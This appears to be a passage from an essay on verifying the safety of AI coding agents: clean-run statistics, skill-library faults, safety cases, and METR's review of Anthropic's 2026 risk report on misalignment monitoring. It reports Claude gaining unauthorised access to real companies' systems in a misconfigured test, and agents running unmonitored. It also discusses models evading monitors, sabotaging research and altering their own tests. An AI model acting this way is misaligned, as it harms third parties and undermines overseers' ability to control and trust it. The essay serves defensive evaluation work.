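The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, though the most experienced programmer's version shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

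The idea is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. But versions from a single model may have more in common than the students' programs did. The same goes for reviewers. On the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, the reviewing agents belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code.

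Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by working out which failures could affect several parts at once and changing the design to prevent them. A team can do something similar with checks on an agent. In the September accident, a code reader, a tester and a user answering a prompt could all have missed the danger because none of them thought of junctions. Limiting the script to the mirror would still have worked if nobody had thought of them.

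### A thousand clean runs

A team that doesn't know its miss rates may point to its record instead. If an agent has done 1,000 jobs without an accident, its failure rate is probably low, and a short calculation shows how low. Let p be the chance of failure in one run. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

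```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p ≈ 3/n       (because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3)

for n = 1,000:  p ≈ 0.3%
```

A record of 1,000 clean runs rules out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but 1,000 runs are too few to show that. An agent that failed in 0.3% of runs would fail about 30 times in its next 10,000 runs.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, one program passed its 200 acceptance tests, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on its failure rate. It then failed 9,656 of the next million tests, or just under 1%. A program with that failure rate would pass 200 such tests about one time in seven, so the acceptance test could not have reliably excluded it.

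Another calculation makes the weakness of a clean record easier to see. Someone who starts out believing that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and then observes n clean runs, should put the chance of another n clean runs at:

```
(n + 1) / (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2
```

After 1,000 runs without an accident, the odds of getting through the next 1,000 without one are therefore about even. Someone with good reasons to trust the agent would start from a more favourable belief and could be more confident, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, not the record. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument about the limits of testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

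Testing alone can't show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. A common target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that engineers can't get the required evidence by multiplying the failure rates of several programs. Engineers would first have to show that the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment can show this at such low failure rates.

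Most work by coding agents doesn't need anything like that reliability, and a popular product can collect three million sessions quickly. If all of them passed without a disaster, its maker could claim a disaster rate below one in a million. But those sessions would be real users' work, so the public would in effect be doing the testing. The maker would also need to know that no disaster had occurred.

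A clean record usually means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the team's monitoring finds 60% of failures, 1,000 apparently clean runs provide only as much evidence as 600 fully monitored ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If the monitoring has stopped working, the runs provide no evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier's operation. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. A lack of alarms from that classifier during those months would have been no evidence of safety.

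### When the code, model or tasks change

The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are comparable, which is hard to ensure when the system keeps changing. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a month and receives a new model every month. After a year without an accident, its owner has 12,000 clean runs and might calculate an upper limit of 0.025%. But only 1,000 of those runs used the current model. If the earlier models' runs don't help predict how this one behaves, the limit is still 0.3%, and it will rise to 100% at the next update because the new model will have no runs.

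In practice, the record of earlier versions is some guide to a new version, and how much it counts depends on what changed. If a programmer changes the function that names files, a reviewer can read the code to check that the function for deleting them is the same as before and doesn't call the changed one. The deletion function's record then still applies. No one can compare two sets of model weights in this way, so replacing the model weakens the earlier evidence about everything the model does. This supports Leahy and Alfour's preference for extending a system with code, provided that the model choosing which code to run stays the same.

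A change of tasks can do as much damage as a change of model. Our function for deleting old files could complete 1,000 jobs safely in folders without links. If the agent then moved to an office where 2% of folders contained a link to a shared drive, the next 1,000 jobs would cause about 20 accidents, with no change to the code. The earlier record would still be accurate, but it would cover only folders without links.

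Ferris and Bonilla compare the present situation to the arrival of compilers. In the 1950s, the Fortran compiler began to write machine instructions that people had written by hand, and checking every instruction became less practical. Engineers turned to proofs that compilers were correct, standard sets of tests, checks of individual translations, and comparisons of several compilers' results on random programs. Most programmers now trust a compiler without reading what it produces.

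The comparison gives some reason for hope, but Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge its limits. A compiler translates a precisely written program, while an agent has to guess what a vague request means. An agent also works on files and services that change from one run to the next, and it may alter the tests meant to check it. A compiler does the same thing every time, so experience with it accumulates, but much less past experience applies to an agent with a new model and 50 new skills.

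Growth is a problem even if every skill receives the same careful review. If review leaves a fault in 1% of the skills it admits, and the faults are independent, then:

```
chance of at least one faulty skill
  in   100 skills:  1 − 0.99^100   = 63%
  in 1,000 skills:  1 − 0.99^1000  = 99.996%
```

The larger library would contain about ten faulty skills on average. To be 95% sure that 1,000 skills contained none, a team would need a review process that left a fault in only about one skill in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, the team would have to find no faults in a sample of about 60,000 reviewed skills to show that the process was that good.

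Faults in a library are probably not independent, because agents copy code and reviewers tend to repeat their mistakes. If faults cluster, the average number stays the same, but the chance of having any is lower than 63%, and a library with one fault is likely to have several. These figures also cover only individual skills, so they leave out harm from combining two skills that are each sound on their own.

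A large library will therefore almost certainly contain faults, however good the reviewers are. The team needs other reasons to believe that those faults won't do serious damage.

### What each check adds to a safety case

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways set out reasons of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument breaks a general claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and lists the assumptions. A critic can then dispute a specific step rather than a general impression.

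Here is a small safety case for the claim that a file-cleaning agent will not permanently destroy anything outside the folder its user chose:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| No stored skill deletes anything outside the chosen folder | Static review: a proof or type check covering every skill | A kind of link missing from the proof's assumptions, or new code that nobody reviewed |
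| If a skill tries to, the damage is small or recoverable | Runtime control: a sandbox, narrow credentials and backups that the agent cannot delete | A sandbox that didn't start, or a backup that nobody can restore |
| The protections are working | Trace analysis: a log of actual deletions, planted test cases and trial restores | An incomplete log, or results that nobody reads |

Static review can support a claim about all runs, including those with inputs nobody has tried. Only a proof or a sound analyser can guarantee such a claim, and only if its assumptions hold. Review by a person or a model supports the weaker claim that a skill probably has no obvious fault. As the library grows, this claim is more likely to be wrong for at least one skill.

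Runtime control can limit damage whether or not the code is correct. If the agent's account can't write to the shared drive, the drive is equally safe with ten skills or 1,000, even if every skill is faulty. Permission prompts and classifiers lack this advantage because they judge actions one at a time, so more actions mean more misses. As a system grows, the case for trusting it should therefore rely increasingly on limiting what the agent can change, rather than on judging its actions better. These limits can't be the whole case, because an agent must be able to change something to do useful work.

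Trace analysis provides evidence that the assumptions behind the other two claims are true. If the log shows a deletion outside the chosen folder, at least one of those assumptions was false, and the team should stop relying on the argument until it knows which. If planted test cases stop triggering alarms, a clean record no longer supports the assumptions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case in which an assumption failed. During security tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Anthropic found three such incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth because the AI agent that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts had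 overlooked the set containing it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Planting a few hundred varied incidents would have given a much better estimate of what the search misses.

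### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The AI company Anthropic has tried to argue for the safety of its own agents in the same way. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models the company had by July 15, including one it used only internally. One of the report's main subjects is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The concern here is catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging research or escaping its developers' control, rather than the loss of somebody's files.

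Anthropic's argument on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. Some are about the models, such as the claims that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Others are about protections. If a known kind of misalignment, or one that appears only in some situations, led to an attempt at catastrophic harm, Anthropic considers the protections "likely" to prevent it. If the attempt came from undetected misalignment across all situations, Anthropic considers them "somewhat likely" to prevent it.

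Anthropic lists all three checks among its protections: reviews of pull requests, sandboxes and blocking classifiers, and monitoring that examines agents' work afterwards. The company concluded that the overall risk was low, after calling it very low in its previous report.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

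That doubt weakens the reassurance a reader can take from the report. In an invented example, a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a company's method gives a rating of "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If the method also gives a "low" rating in 80% of cases where the risk is high, that rating should reduce the reader's estimate only to 17%. If it does so in just 10% of those cases, the estimate should fall to about 3%. The same reasoning applies to any check that nobody has tested on known failures.

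Jurkovic and colleagues had particular doubts about monitoring. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public version also contains some warnings. Its contents, as Mowshowitz lists them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, include a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

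Limited capability is a perfectly good reason to believe that a system is safe today. The trouble is that it gets weaker as models improve, and that the checks may get weaker at the same time. The risk of a catastrophe from a misaligned model is roughly a product of three probabilities:

```
risk = P(the model attempts it)
     × P(it is capable, if it attempts it)
     × P(the checks fail, if it attempts it and is capable)
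```

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being capable of a catastrophe and that the checks would fail 10% of the time. A later model has a 50% chance of being capable, and it is also better at writing innocent-looking code and avoiding monitors, so the checks fail 40% of the time. If both models are equally likely to make the attempt, the risk is 200 times as high for the later model. It would be 50 times as high if the checks still failed only 10% of the time. More capability weakens two parts of the argument at once, which is another case of the problem of shared causes.

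A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with the much weaker models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had already relied partly on limited capabilities. This reason for confidence seems to be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

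Anthropic does not appear to have answered the October review point by point, but some of its other announcements bear on the criticisms. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published after the period the risk report covers, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These steps should narrow the gaps in coverage.

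Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks before publication.

Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. That could allow a direct test of how much the monitors miss.

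Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason may be legitimate, but the redactions leave the public to rely on METR's judgement.

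Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A statement that harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" is hard to prove wrong. A company could instead state that its monitors catch at least 95% of planted sabotage attempts within an hour, across all internal use. An evaluator could test that claim and retest it with every new model.
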